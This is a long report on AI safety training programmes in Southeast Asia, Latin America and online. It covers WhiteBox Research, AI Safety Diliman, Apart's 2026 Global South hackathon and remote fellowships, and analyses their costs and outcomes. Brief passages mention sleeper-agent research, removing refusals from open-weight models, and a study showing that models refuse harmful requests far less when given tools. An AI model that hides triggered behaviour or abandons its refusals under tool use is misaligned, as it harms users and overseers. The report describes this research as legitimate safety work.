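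They argued for Manila on the grounds that people speak English, visas are easy to get, and a furnished one-bedroom flat costs $250 to $400 a month. Replying to a commenter, they agreed that visiting Berkeley was worthwhile for people who could afford it, but thought many Southeast Asians couldn't. But cheap rent and easy visas matter most to people coming from abroad, and WhiteBox didn't plan to open the fellowship to the rest of the region until its third round.

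### How thirteen people got in, and what they learned

Applicants first solved Bongard problems, which involve finding the rule that separates two sets of drawings. They also wrote about two essays on alignment, including one on how a model might evade interpretability tools. They then worked on coding problems that were hard even with GPT-4's help, and had an unstructured interview modelled on a podcast by the economist Tyler Cowen. Thirteen of the 53 applicants got in.

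The trainees were 18 to 26 years old, with an average age of 21. One had a silver medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics, and another spoke Lojban, an artificial language based on formal logic. Selecting people with puzzles gives students from unknown universities a fair chance, but it also favors people who would probably have done well anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the training added.

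The training phase ran from 24 February to 11 May 2024. WhiteBox Research asked for 10 to 15 hours a week, mostly in one eight-hour Saturday session. Participants studied the material beforehand and spent class time on exercises, which they submitted online for feedback. Because the participants had so little experience, the staff expected to spend much of this phase on prerequisites and leave more of the interpretability material until later. Near the end, a two-day hackathon introduced TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting and changing what happens inside a language model.

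Ten of the 13 continued to a research phase from June to August. Six worked alone on questions from interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's public list of 200 open problems. Two joined an Apart Research project on dangerous cyber abilities, and another two studied "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger sets off hidden bad behaviour. WhiteBox asked for outside mentors who could give each fellow or pair about 45 minutes a week by video, and found three.

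Fellows who finished received 10,000 pesos, or about $178. Over 24 weeks, that is 50 to 75 cents an hour, compared with about $7 for AISAR scholars in Buenos Aires. A student living with their parents can accept the lower rate, but a graduate paying rent would need another job that left Saturdays free.

### From "an" to "has"

The winning project at the training hackathon, "We has an neuron", copied an earlier study, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*. GPT-2 is an old, small language model that writes one piece of text at a time, so it has to choose between "a" and "an" before writing the next word. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* traced much of the model's preference for "an" to a single neuron.

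Researchers often look for such a neuron by giving the model two similar sentences, one that should lead to "a" and one that should lead to "an". They then copy internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time. If copying a single component changes the answer, that component probably has a large effect on the model's choice. The Manila team used the earlier study's methods to look for the components that affect whether the model chooses "has" or "have".

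This is a good exercise for beginners because the right answer follows from grammar and the test sentences can differ by one letter, as "the dog" and "the dogs" do. It is much simpler than finding out whether a model is deceiving anyone. A component that controls the verb in a few test sentences may also have quite different functions elsewhere. WhiteBox didn't expect immediately useful research from its fellows, and chose Nanda's problems mainly as practice.

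Two projects in Apart's hackathons dealt more directly with misuse. Four fellows came third and won $300 with a test of whether models refuse dangerous questions. "Beyond Refusal" won first place and $1,000 for work on removing hazards from open-weight models. This is a more ambitious aim, since someone who downloads a model can often strip out its refusals. Only one of the entry's three authors was a fellow, and another, Kyle Reynoso, worked for WhiteBox, so the first prize is weaker evidence about the training than the third place is.

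Apart invited all five prize-winning fellows to join its research fellowship. WhiteBox, one of the few groups to publish odds on its own success, then raised one of its estimates from 52 to 75 percent. This was the chance that at least one fellow would get a substantial research place by the end of 2024 thanks to the programme. It gave only a 54 percent chance that fellows would solve or make real progress on four of Nanda's problems by September.

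### What it cost, and whether it still runs

WhiteBox's first funder was Renan Araujo, the co-founder of Condor Camp, who gave $12,000 from a budget he distributed through Manifund. He liked the idea of a programme in a populous region that had few others, but expected the young team to struggle to find experienced mentors. Most of the later money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism.

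| Funder | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Renan Araujo, through Manifund | 2023 | $12,000 |
| Other Manifund donors | 2023 | $420 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | November 2023 | $61,460 |
| Manifund donors | 2024 | $2,005 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | September 2024 | $93,200 |
| Total | | $169,085 |

The total may be too low, because Tan mentions two grants from the Long-Term Future Fund for the first cohort. Even so, that fund supplied over 90 percent of the known money. WhiteBox asked for $136,240 for its second cohort and received about 1.5 percent of it from the public, an even smaller share than Condor got from its appeal the same year.

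The 2023 funding was about $5,700 for each of the first 13 participants, roughly twice the cost of a place at Condor's South African camp and less than half the cost of an AISAR scholarship. It paid for five months of teaching and supervision, but also for the staff's own training.

WhiteBox seems to have stopped at the end of its second cohort or soon afterwards. It had money for that cohort until about April 2025 and hoped to start a regional round in June. Tan now works for 80,000 Hours and writes about WhiteBox in the past tense. Reynoso, its former learning director, went on to a fellowship at Pivotal Research. According to an event notice, he mentored fellows "across APAC", the Asia-Pacific region, so part of the regional plan may have gone ahead. The founders don't appear to have announced a closure or given a reason for one, and there is no mention of one on WhiteBox's undated donation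 page.

### AI Safety Diliman

Some of the same people are involved in a newer group at the University of the Philippines Diliman. Its president, Lexley Villasis, was third author on "Beyond Refusal". She had also done outreach for Condor Global SEA, a camp in Singapore that, judging by its name, seems to be linked to Condor Camp. Reynoso spoke at the Diliman group's *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, which 25 people attended. The group gets support from Kairos, an American non-profit that backs university groups, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) handles its money, as it does for ILINA.

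AI Safety Diliman argues that the Philippines imports AI systems and has no control over how companies train them, but must still deal with biased hiring software, election deepfakes and moderation tools that misclassify local posts. The group wants to know which risks matter most in such a country and how to govern them.

AI Safety Diliman's main programme is the AI Governance Accelerator, ten weeks of seminars and mentored team projects for students and people early in their careers. The first cohort was due to present its work on 24 May 2026. The group's *AI Governance Accelerator Project Demo Day* lists nine projects, including one on how Philippine AI bills are based on a misreading of the country's place in the supply chain and another on AI in the courts. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) describes a third, which brings call-centre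 and other outsourcing workers together to discuss how AI changes their targets and how employers monitor them.

The most technical project asks language models about the impeachment of Sara Duterte, who was elected vice-president in 2022. The team checks whether a model takes a side, avoids the question, or changes its answer depending on the question's wording or language. If the answer changes, two voters could ask the same question and get different accounts.

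Because a model's answers vary by chance, the results will be hard to interpret unless the team first repeats each question in identical words, as Carro and colleagues did in Buenos Aires. Translation can also unintentionally make a question more hostile, so a difference between English and Filipino answers may not come from the model's politics. Avoiding the subject may not be neutral, since a model that won't discuss an impeachment at all is not much use to a voter who wants to know the charges.

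Policy projects suit a group with little money because they need almost no computing power and the relevant government agencies are in the same city. Getting those agencies' attention is a harder test than a demo day, and it is too early to tell whether the projects will succeed.

### AI Safety Asia

AI Safety Asia (AISA), a non-profit established in 2024, works with officials more than students. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Asia (AISA)* places it in Manila. AISA held its first roundtable in Jakarta. WhiteBox and a state science institute supported the second, an online event for Manila in October 2024, according to DOST-ASTI's *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents virtual roundtable on Asia's perspective* (2024). The event's title was a question about whether AI safety meant "X Risks or Spectrum of Risks", which is close to the division between the narrow and broad senses of the term.

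AISA seems to be concerned with AI arms races and accidents with misaligned systems as well as mass automation of jobs. Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025) describes an AISA planning tool that models all three. Leaders are meant to work through these scenarios in workshops and write plans for responding to them.

Its pilot training scheme, AISA Scholars, is a 12-week fellowship for junior researchers and government staff, starting with the Philippines and Indonesia (Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy*). Training civil servants may avoid a problem with the student programmes, which is that a graduate who learns interpretability in Manila has to look abroad for most jobs that use it. Officials could use what they learn in the posts they already have.

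AISA produced its main publication, *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), with Brookings. Brookings says the publication covers policy in 11 countries, from Singapore to Timor-Leste, and draws some of its recommendations from six AISA roundtables. Lyantoniette Chua, an AISA co-founder, also advises a website that maps AI policies across the region (SEA AI Observatory's *Mapping AI Policies Across Southeast Asia*).

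Much of the work of AI Safety Asia (AISA) is private, which makes it harder for outsiders to check than a report or a policy map. For the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, AISA planned a ministerial session on how Asian governments should handle an AI crisis, two or three closed follow-up calls, and a short memo for attendees only. Officials may speak more freely in private, but donors have to rely largely on AISA's word for what the meetings achieved.

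### Groups with little public record

Sri Lanka AI SGE, in Colombo, has a website covering safety, governance and ethics, and wants to specialise in governance. The site describes the group's plans more clearly than its work to date. The group is interested in organisations that build a reputation by publishing articles without running courses, and mistakenly cites AI Safety South Africa, which has taught large courses, as a "proven" example.

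The Colombo group also admires AI Safety Vietnam, which publishes safety material in Vietnamese and English at antoan.ai, and would like to do the same in Sinhala and Tamil. This description is nearly all the information available about the Vietnamese group, although results from a June 2026 hackathon are better evidence of research in Vietnam. There is equally little information about Safe AI Philippines. A co-founder was due to give an online talk in August 2026 (UP Intelligent Systems Center's *Making the case for working on AI safety and governance*), which shows only that the group exists.

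There is better evidence of interested individuals in Indonesia and Malaysia than of local groups. The 14 participants at a training camp in Singapore in September 2025 included people from both countries and the Philippines, according to one participant's account, *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*.

### Governments that want AI, within limits

Southeast Asia has more than 700 million people, many of them young and online, according to Brookings' *AI safety governance in Southeast Asia* (2025). Unlike Latin America, where Spanish and Portuguese reach most people, the region has no shared language apart from English, so a course or safety test in Vietnamese is little help in Indonesia. Singapore, a rich country in the region, has a state institute that tests models and helps regional partners learn to test them.

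Governments elsewhere in the region are keen to use AI. The Philippine science department reports that its main AI programme produced prototypes for uses such as traffic management and trained more than 400 researchers, officials and small-business staff in its first year (*DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program with R&D Prototypes*). Malaysia's National AI Office has a working group on safety, but it is one of seven (Aw, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). Yeoh and Jun-E Tan worry in *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia* that the worldwide turn towards faster development in 2025 has made regional cooperation on risks more necessary and harder.

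Despite enthusiasm for AI in the region, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily restricted Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after people used it to make nonconsensual sexual images. The Philippines conditionally restored access after xAI removed Grok's image-manipulation and sexually explicit features (US-ASEAN Business Council's *Philippines joins regional action to address concerns over generative AI tools*).

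The government of a country with no frontier AI developer blocked a product and got a safer version, which is a better example of influence than most of those in ILINA's paper on "bystander" countries. The block worked against a visible harm that was already illegal, at the point where the product reached local users. Blocking a website would do much less about a dangerous model that a company was still training abroad.

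## The Global South AI Safety Hackathon of June 2026

From 19 to 21 June 2026, Apart Research ran a research sprint for people in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. Local organisers hosted 17 physical hubs, and teams could also enter from elsewhere. Each team had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical AI safety, AI security, responsible AI or AI governance. Apart received 216 reports and named six winners and seven honourable mentions.

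The 2026 hackathon was far bigger than the region's early attempts. *Chilean AIS Hackathon Retrospective* (Covarrubias, Solar and Weibel, 2023) describes Chile's first AI safety hackathon, where 40 students produced 13 entries. The 2026 hubs varied a good deal. Secure AI Futures Lab's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* lists IIT Delhi, an elite engineering university, as the New Delhi venue, while Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon Lusaka* invited complete newcomers.

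Apart Research offers hackathon participants whose reports stand out a place in its Studio programme and then in its Fellowship.

*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026), by the hub's organiser, is the fullest public account of the results. Apart reserved three winning places for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. Colombian teams took all three Latin American places, each with a $1,000 prize. One team studied which steps in a model's reasoning lead to socially biased answers, and the other two chose subjects more specific to Colombia.

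### Counting drone attacks

Coldron, a winner from the Bogotá hub, is an open dataset of attacks that illegal armed groups in Colombia have carried out with modified commercial drones. It includes an analysis of how to govern such drones. The Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026) reports that Colombia now has more such attacks than any other country in the Americas. The Guardian (2026) gives two counts of the attacks, one from the conflict monitor ACLED and one from the Colombian government.

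| Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 1 | 38 | 149 |
| Defence ministry | 0 | 61 | 333 |

Both counts rise steeply, but the ministry's figure for 2025 is more than twice ACLED's. The two may define an attack differently. If a group flies five drones in one night, for example, one source may count one attack and the other five. The ministry may also hear from its own patrols about failed attacks that the press doesn't report.

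To find out, a researcher would need a public list of incidents with a date, place and source for each. Compiling one requires reading regional news in Spanish and telling the armed groups apart, so a team in London or San Francisco would be unlikely to try. Someone would also need to keep adding to the list after the hackathon weekend.

Whether this counts as AI safety depends on the definition, because a person can fly a commercial drone with little help from AI. The connection is probably autonomous weapons, a subject Gelves had proposed for the hackathon. Data on how fast armed groups adopted piloted drones could help predict how fast they would adopt autonomous ones.

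### Does a model guess that its user is Colombian?

Six people at the Universidad Autónoma de Occidente in Cali, working without a hub, were the third Latin American winners. In *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model infers from a single clue that a user is Colombian, even if its answer never mentions the country. Such a guess could lead to stereotyped answers without the user knowing why.

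The Cali team used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's internal activations in ordinary words. Its developers had found a case in which a model seemed to infer that a user was Russian before the text clearly indicated it. The team wrote 15 scenarios in both Spanish and English, making 30 prompts. Five scenarios contained an obvious Colombian reference, five had one subtle clue, such as the name of Bogotá's TransMilenio transit system, and five had neither.

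The team recorded the model's internal values at four points in each prompt, including the end, and had the tool describe them. Another model, Claude Sonnet, then checked each description for a nationality and had to quote the words that showed it.

At the last point, the descriptions mentioned a nationality for seven of the nine prompts with a subtle clue and two of the ten without one. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.023). But that comparison counts any nationality, and the tool often named the wrong country, such as Spain or Turkey. Colombia appeared in the descriptions for only one of the nine prompts with a clue and none of the ten without, a difference that would arise by chance nearly half the time. Potes Velasco and colleagues still cite the 0.023 in their conclusion as if it applied to Colombia.

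Even the broader result is fragile. The team ran the same test at all four points, and correcting for that would raise p to about 0.09. The Spanish and English versions of a scenario are also too alike to count as fully separate evidence.

The team calls its evidence "directional" and advises anyone who reuses the tool to check which country it names. This useful advice came from reading the odd cases one at a time. In one, an English question about ajiaco, a traditional Colombian dish, produced a description that mentioned "Colombian paella". It is unclear whether the mistake came from the model or the tool.

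### What two organisers spent

Gelves is a political scientist who had never been to a hackathon before he organised one. He started preparing six weeks ahead for AI Safety Colombia, a community that had partnered with ML4Good on a ten-day training camp in 2025. He asked the 179 applicants what problem they would work on and how they would begin. He accepted about 60, and 33 came on the Friday.

In Mexico, a team of volunteers spent about three months preparing hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (AI Safety México, Montalvo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 106 people registered and 65 took part, three of them online. It doesn't mention choosing among applicants. Most participants were students or early in their careers, and none had done AI safety research before. Many expected to build a product, so mentors had to steer them towards a research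 question.

| | Bogotá | Mérida and Guadalajara |
|---|---|---|
| Applied or registered | 179 | 106 |
| Took part | 33 | 65 |
| Cash cost | $3,430 | about $2,275 |
| Cost per participant | $104 | $35 |
| Reports | 11 | 19 |
| Cost per report | $312 | about $120 |
| Reports in the top fifth | 6 | 1 |
| Winners and honourable mentions | 4 | 0 |

Food accounts for much of the difference in cost. Gelves spent $1,594 on catering, or $48 per participant, more than the Mexican organisers spent per person in total. He had paid for catering for 40 people through to Sunday, when only 24 were still working. The house, furniture and equipment cost another $28 per participant, while universities and public bodies in Mexico provided venues for free.

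Neither budget covers the full cost. Gelves says his leaves out only the organisers' time, but participants also used their own mobile data because the internet was unreliable, and paid their own computing bills because he had secured no computing credits. Organisers in Da Nang advertised such credits on their event page, Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. The Mexican event, which had 65 participants, relied on unpaid work by 6 organisers, 12 speakers, 12 judges, 6 mentors and 6 volunteers, with some people filling two roles.

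No one seems to have recorded the organisers' hours, so any value for them is a guess. BAISH, the Buenos Aires group, budgets $3,000 a month for a full-time organiser, or about $17 an hour. At that rate, if each of the six Mexican organisers gave five hours a week for three months, their time would be worth about $6,700, three times their cash budget. Gelves's time would be worth about $2,100 if he gave 20 hours a week for six weeks. Including this time, the cost per participant would be about $140 in Mexico and $167 in Bogotá, a much smaller gap.

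Apart also paid for the prizes, judging and online platform, and all but $400 of the Bogotá hub's costs. Six prizes of $1,000 would add $28 per report. The Mexican organisers thank Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy, so it may have paid for part of the event.

### Did working at a hub help?

Gelves published a table showing how many projects from each hub city the judges placed in the top 5, 10 and 20 percent. Subtracting the hub cities' counts from the total gives approximate figures for projects from elsewhere.

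| | Projects | Winners | Honourable mentions | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá | 11 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Other 16 hubs | 118 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| Elsewhere | 87 | 4 | 2 | about 6 | about 12 | about 13 |
| Total | 216 | 6 | 7 | about 11 | about 22 | about 43 |

Of the 129 hub projects, 30 (23 percent) reached the top fifth, compared with about 15 percent of the 87 other projects. Much of that lead came from Bogotá. Among the remaining hubs, the share was 20 percent, the same as the average for the whole event. However, only 8 percent of hub projects reached the top tenth, compared with about 14 percent of the others. Both winners from Asia-Pacific and the only winner from Africa also came from outside the hub cities.

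These differences could easily be luck. If hubs had no effect, a gap as large as the one in the top fifth would still appear more than one time in ten.

The table also doesn't cleanly separate people who worked at a hub from those who worked at home. Except in Bogotá, it relies on the city each team reported, so a team that stayed at home in New Delhi counts towards the New Delhi hub. The Mexican organisers report 19 projects, but the table has only 14 for their two cities, and three online participants are unlikely to have produced the other five. Da Nang's event page shows 16 people attending, but the table has one project there.

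Self-selection could have raised or lowered the hubs' scores. Gelves favoured applicants who already knew something about AI safety, which would help Bogotá's results even if the house and the mentors made no difference. Other hubs attracted beginners, and experienced researchers with a fast connection at home had less reason to travel. With more than four applicants per place, Gelves could have chosen randomly among the borderline applicants and asked those not chosen to enter from home. Comparing the two groups' reports would have been a much better test of the hub's effect.

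Gelves was also ranking his own hub, using an internal Apart catalogue that outsiders can't check. He doesn't seem to have picked a flattering measure, since Bogotá has the most projects in all three top groups. If every project had the same one-in-five chance, a hub with 11 entries would get six or more into the top fifth only about 1 percent of the time, but that figure applies to a hub chosen in advance, and the best of 17 hubs will usually look impressive. The placements are still better evidence than Bogotá's two wins, because Colombian teams competed for the wins only against other Latin Americans. The regional quotas were also uneven. Latin America had three winning places and 45 hub projects, Asia-Pacific had two and 52 projects, and Africa had one and 32 projects.

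Six of the 17 projects from Vietnam's three hubs ranked in the top fifth, compared with four of the 35 from India's two hubs.

One of AI Safety México's 19 projects reached the top fifth and four reached the top half, which the group calls notable. If the projects had been average, about four would have reached the top fifth and nine or ten the top half. Below-average scores are understandable for first-time researchers, many of them students, but they are evidence against the organisers' conclusion that prior experience mattered less than they had expected.

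### Was organisers' time the limit?

Gelves argues that the main limit in Bogotá was organisers' time, rather than talent or money. Far more people applied than he could take, and the hub cost little per person. He organised it on nights and weekends around a full-time job. Participants wanted to continue afterwards, but he didn't have enough time to support them.

The claim about money is hard to accept as stated, because paying for an organiser's time takes money, and Gelves ends by asking for funding to do the job full-time. At BAISH's rate, a year of an organiser's time would cost $36,000, more than ten times the hub's cash budget. His experience better supports the narrower claim that money for a weekend event is easier to find than money for a salary. Apart gave Gelves, a first-time organiser, about $3,030, but he has no funding for work between events.

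Senior talent was also scarce. The 179 applications show interest more than ability. According to Gelves, Colombia's best technical safety researchers mostly live abroad, so technical teams had to rely on online mentors. The teams told him they deserved more help in person. He is also still looking for an experienced co-director. A salary might attract one, but it wouldn't bring the technical mentors back to Colombia. BAISH, which he hopes to copy, also expects finding the right people to be its biggest difficulty.

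Gelves spent about $330 on AI tools, which saved him some time. He used them to build a website, find WhatsApp groups and draft messages to those groups. He also spent $180 on LinkedIn advertising, which brought in only one application. On the opening evening, a volunteer gave an AI-generated talk on governance that Gelves hadn't reviewed, and it was poorly received. He thinks the weak opening may have contributed to lower attendance over the rest of the weekend.

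The Mexican event had more organisers and twice as long to prepare, but fewer highly ranked projects. This suggests that extra organising time won't produce better reports by itself. It doesn't refute Gelves, though, because the Mexican organisers apparently accepted everyone who registered. The benefit of the extra time may come later, when someone can meet participants, find them mentors and keep a study group going.

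### What happened afterwards

Of the 16 people at the Bogotá hub who answered Apart's survey, 14 said they were trying to move into AI safety, and nine were continuing their project or starting related work. Gelves advises caution about the first figure. About half of those who came on the first day didn't answer, and people may feel more committed just after an exciting weekend than a few months later.

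Few firm results are public so far. The Cali team has released its paper, and Apart accepted a Mexican project on AI and national sovereignty into its Fellowship. In July, Bogotá's teams were still waiting to hear about places in Apart's programmes, and one of the hub's speakers was discussing a new research group with AI Safety Colombia. Other projects among the 216 may well be continuing unreported, since most teams have no organiser writing publicly about them.

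A good weekend report shows that its authors can choose a manageable question, gather some evidence and finish on time, but it shows much less about whether they can rule out other explanations for a result, which usually takes longer. One of Bogotá's honourable mentions examined why the internal signal associated with refusal weakens when a language model acts as an agent. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo et al., 2026) addresses a closely related question, using work done at KU Leuven in Belgium over a much longer period.

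The researchers gave eight models the same harmful requests, first as ordinary conversation and then with tools that could carry them out. Refusal rates fell in all eight, by 16 to 84 percentage points. One Llama model refused 94 percent of requests in conversation but only 10 percent when told to use a tool. Part of the drop appeared once the model had access to the tool, even if it was told to reply in words. The models' internal activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests, so the models seemed to register the harm without refusing.

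Rodríguez and colleagues reached that conclusion by varying one condition at a time, wording each instruction three ways and comparing the neurons they had identified with a matched random set. Two people could hardly do all that in 48 hours. Earlier papers had already reported the drop in refusals, so the Bogotá pair may have got their question from them, but they still picked one that specialists thought worth a full study.

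Selecting people through a weekend hackathon also excludes some capable ones. Colombia held a national election on the hackathon's final Sunday, and one of Bogotá's strongest accepted applicants had to work at the polls. Twelve participants stayed until 5 am to finish, which is difficult for anyone with small children or an early shift on Monday. Teams that couldn't afford to rent computing power had fewer experiments to choose from. Judges also can't easily tell how much of a report came from an AI tool. A mentor who works with someone for several months in Apart's Fellowship is much more likely to find out.

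## Online courses and remote fellowships, and their reliance on English

A software developer in Medellín or Kampala who did well in the June 2026 hackathon would probably have to continue online, because few cities in the Global South have anyone who can supervise safety research. Several programmes accept applicants from any country, and most let participants begin without a visa or a career break, but they rarely pay and they expect good English.

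Her most likely route starts with a BlueDot Impact course and continues with a mentored project through SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. She could then try for Apart Research's fellowship or Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship, though the latter would require her to move.

| Programme | Time | Pay | Share accepted | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact course | 25 or 30 hours | None | No public figure | November 2026 |
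| SPAR | 3 months, 5 to 20 hours a week | Apparently none | 13 to 33% of applicants | Round ending May 2026 |
| Apart fellowship | 12 to 24 weeks, 10 to 30 hours a week | None by default | About 2 to 8% of hackathon projects | Mid-2026 |
| Impact Academy fellowship | 3 to 6 months, full-time | Salary and living costs | No public figure | Deadline of December 2024 |

All four programmes recruit worldwide, but none appears to publish its participants' countries, so the share of places going to people in the Global South is unclear.

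### A free course and a part-time project

Most people begin with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a free course that takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. The developer could then spend another 30 hours on BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*, which is also free. For each unit of the technical course, she would read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight other participants and an expert facilitator for two hours on Zoom. BlueDot runs groups across many time zones, so she could keep her job. Graduates can go on to a project sprint, and BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project* offers them small grants for computing.

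Many people who start an online course do not finish it. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67 percent of participants in an earlier BlueDot course attended the eighth session and half completed a project. BlueDot rated 56 percent of the submitted projects as high quality, so a little over a quarter of participants produced a high-quality project. Volunteers at AI Safety East Africa ran a course that 22 of 40 learners finished. That compares respectably with the result at BlueDot, which has raised $71 million, though the two organisations may define finishing differently.

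There is little evidence on jobs. BlueDot claims that 25 percent of graduates find impactful roles within six months, and it has also evaluated its 2022 alignment course. According to the evaluation's title, listed on BlueDot Impact's *Blog*, the share working on AI safety rose from 5 percent before the course to 37 percent after. The course may have caused only part of this rise, because people often take such a course when they already plan to change jobs, and the field was growing quickly in those years.

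SPAR would give the developer her first regular contact with a researcher. Its mentors have come from organisations such as Redwood Research, METR and Google DeepMind, whose staff she would be unlikely to meet in Medellín. Mentors commit 2 to 10 hours a week, and the project ends with a Demo Day that safety organisations attend.

According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13 percent of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 20 percent of those who applied to three to five and 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten. SPAR therefore sensibly recommends applying widely, but each extra application seems to add less than the first, probably because people apply first to the projects that suit them best. If every application had the same chance of success, the 13 percent figure implies that someone who sent eight would get in about half the time,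 which is more than the 33 percent reported for six to ten. Each project also asks its own questions, and the number of applications per project ranged from five to 249, so an applicant with a full-time job may do better to look for an unpopular project than to answer ten sets of questions.

SPAR's spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, about 50 percent more than the previous round. SPAR says that past participants have published at leading machine-learning conferences and found jobs in AI safety, but it does not say how many.

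### Two fellowships, one of them remote

People enter Apart Research's own fellowship through hackathons, not by applying directly. According to Apart's *Fellowships*, Apart invites the teams behind the best 5 to 20 percent of hackathon projects to its Studio, where they spend seven or eight weeks writing up their work and planning next steps. About 40 percent of Studio participants continue to the fellowship. The rest still get feedback on a research proposal, and Apart may invite reliable participants to join another team if their own proposal failed.

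Apart's fellows work with a project manager and get a little help from outside experts. This lets it support teams on subjects with few available mentors, but a fellow may finish without a well-known researcher who can recommend her. Apart pays for computing and conference travel. It doesn't normally pay a stipend, though its managers help fellows apply for outside grants.

By November 2025 Apart Research had taken 105 fellows, who had 22 peer-reviewed publications. Its recent cost was about $5,000 per fellow. A place on AISAR, the Buenos Aires scholarship, cost more than twice as much, but $3,600 of that went to the scholar. Apart also counts 30 placements at other organisations, but this doesn't give a placement rate for fellows, because some of the people it credits to its programmes seem to have got their jobs mainly through a hackathon project.

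A commenter on Manifund asked how anyone could know that the people Apart Research supports wouldn't have succeeded without it. Apart replied that a peer-reviewed paper is often critical at this stage of a career, and that these people would be less likely to produce one without its help. As evidence for the first claim, it cited fellows who had spent most of a job interview discussing their Apart project. That suggests the project helped, but the people Apart attracts have a median of 4.3 years' professional experience, and some would have found another way into the field. An analysis of 647 alumni from nine fellowships found that 9 of Apart's 52 went on to another fellowship, a higher rate than at most of the others.

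The remote format may also be changing. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, a 2026 profile of Apart's chief executive, describes a full-time, in-person Apart Fellowship of six to eight weeks in which only the mentors work remotely. This could be an addition to the remote programme, but if it is a replacement, the developer would have to take leave and travel.

Impact Academy accepts applications from anywhere but places its fellows in person. Its *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* lists Britain's AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a research non-profit, among the partners. The fellowship covers salary, living expenses and research costs, and fellows who perform well might stay on. YouthhubAfrica, which advertised the fellowship to African applicants, said that selection took four to six weeks and that pay would depend on location.

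Placements depended on visas. Fellows whose visas were late could work from shared offices in "global AI safety hubs", but this helped little if they needed visas for those places too. The last known deadline was 31 December 2024, and there is no public sign of a later round or of what the fellows did next. Impact Academy also helped set up Axiom Futures, which ran a two-month, full-time pilot fellowship for Indian researchers in 2024 and an online careers course.

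If the developer took both BlueDot courses and did the minimum at SPAR and Apart, she would work about 240 hours, or six full working weeks, without pay, not counting the hackathon, the Studio or any applications. AISAR would pay her about $1,700 for the same number of hours.

### What remote work provides, and what it lacks

The strongest argument for remote programmes is that they bring in mentors who aren't available locally. The organisers of Chile's first AI safety hackathon, in 2023, knew few people in the country with experience in the field, so they asked mentors abroad to join online. The 26 participants surveyed by the AI Safety Group at UC Chile rated the mentors' help at 4.4 out of 5. Participants could attend the hackathon in person or online, and the organisers didn't expect such a strong preference for attending in person, which 40 people chose, compared with 10 online.

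Remote work also helps people whom immigration rules would exclude. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* pays $21,000 for three months in Washington, but it is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States, and GovAI won't sponsor a visa. Future Impact Group runs part-time, remote-first projects to reach people held back by where they live or how much time they have.

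These programmes mainly lack informal contact. A fellow in an office hears about unfinished projects and upcoming jobs at lunch, and her mentor sees how she handles a setback. A SPAR mentor who gives two hours a week spends about 25 hours on a project, possibly divided among several mentees. That is enough time to judge the work, but not always enough to write a detailed reference.

Nobody seems to have compared similar people in remote and in-person versions of the same programme. The best available evaluation is PIBBSS's retrospective on its 2024 research fellowship. The programme director organised extra events in London, and some fellows said they got a lot from them. Agustín Martinez Suñé, who now helps run AISAR, was a fellow that year.

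Programmes with enough money tend to add in-person time, which suggests their organisers think it matters. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has let fellows work remotely but requires them all to start with a two-week residency in Washington, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026). MATS, a research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley, prefers fellows to come in person and considers remote work only for exceptional candidates.

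Some remote fellowships, however, pay well. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers $18,000 for three months, or $24,000 for senior fellows, with another $3,000 for those based in Washington or London. Center for Humane Technology's *CHT’s Emerging Voices in AI and Society Fellowship* pays $30,000 for 15 hours of remote work a week over six months, or about $77 an hour, but it had only three places. Ten of the weekly hours must overlap with the working day on the American east coast. This is easy from Medellín, but fellows in Manila would have to work at night, since 9 a.m. in New York is 9 or 10 p.m. there.

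SPAR and Apart have chosen to take more people instead of paying fewer. Unpaid places are reasonable for someone with a steady salary and free evenings, and 74 percent of Apart's participants are working professionals, but they are much harder on a recent graduate who is helping to support a family. The programs could compromise by keeping most places unpaid and offering a stipend of AISAR's size to those who can show they need it. At $7 an hour, a stipend for 240 hours of Apart's fellowship would cost about $1,700 per person, a third of what Apart already spends on each fellow.

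### English at each step

Participants also need English at every stage. BlueDot Impact's two-hour discussions leave about 13 minutes of speaking time per person, so someone who needs longer to form a sentence may say very little. Its *Frontier AI Governance* course requires no technical background but tells applicants to come ready to write and to defend their views. SPAR advises applicants to cite particular papers and explain the reasoning behind a proposed experiment, and expects policy applicants to have strong writing samples. In all of these settings, people can mistake weak English for weak reasoning.

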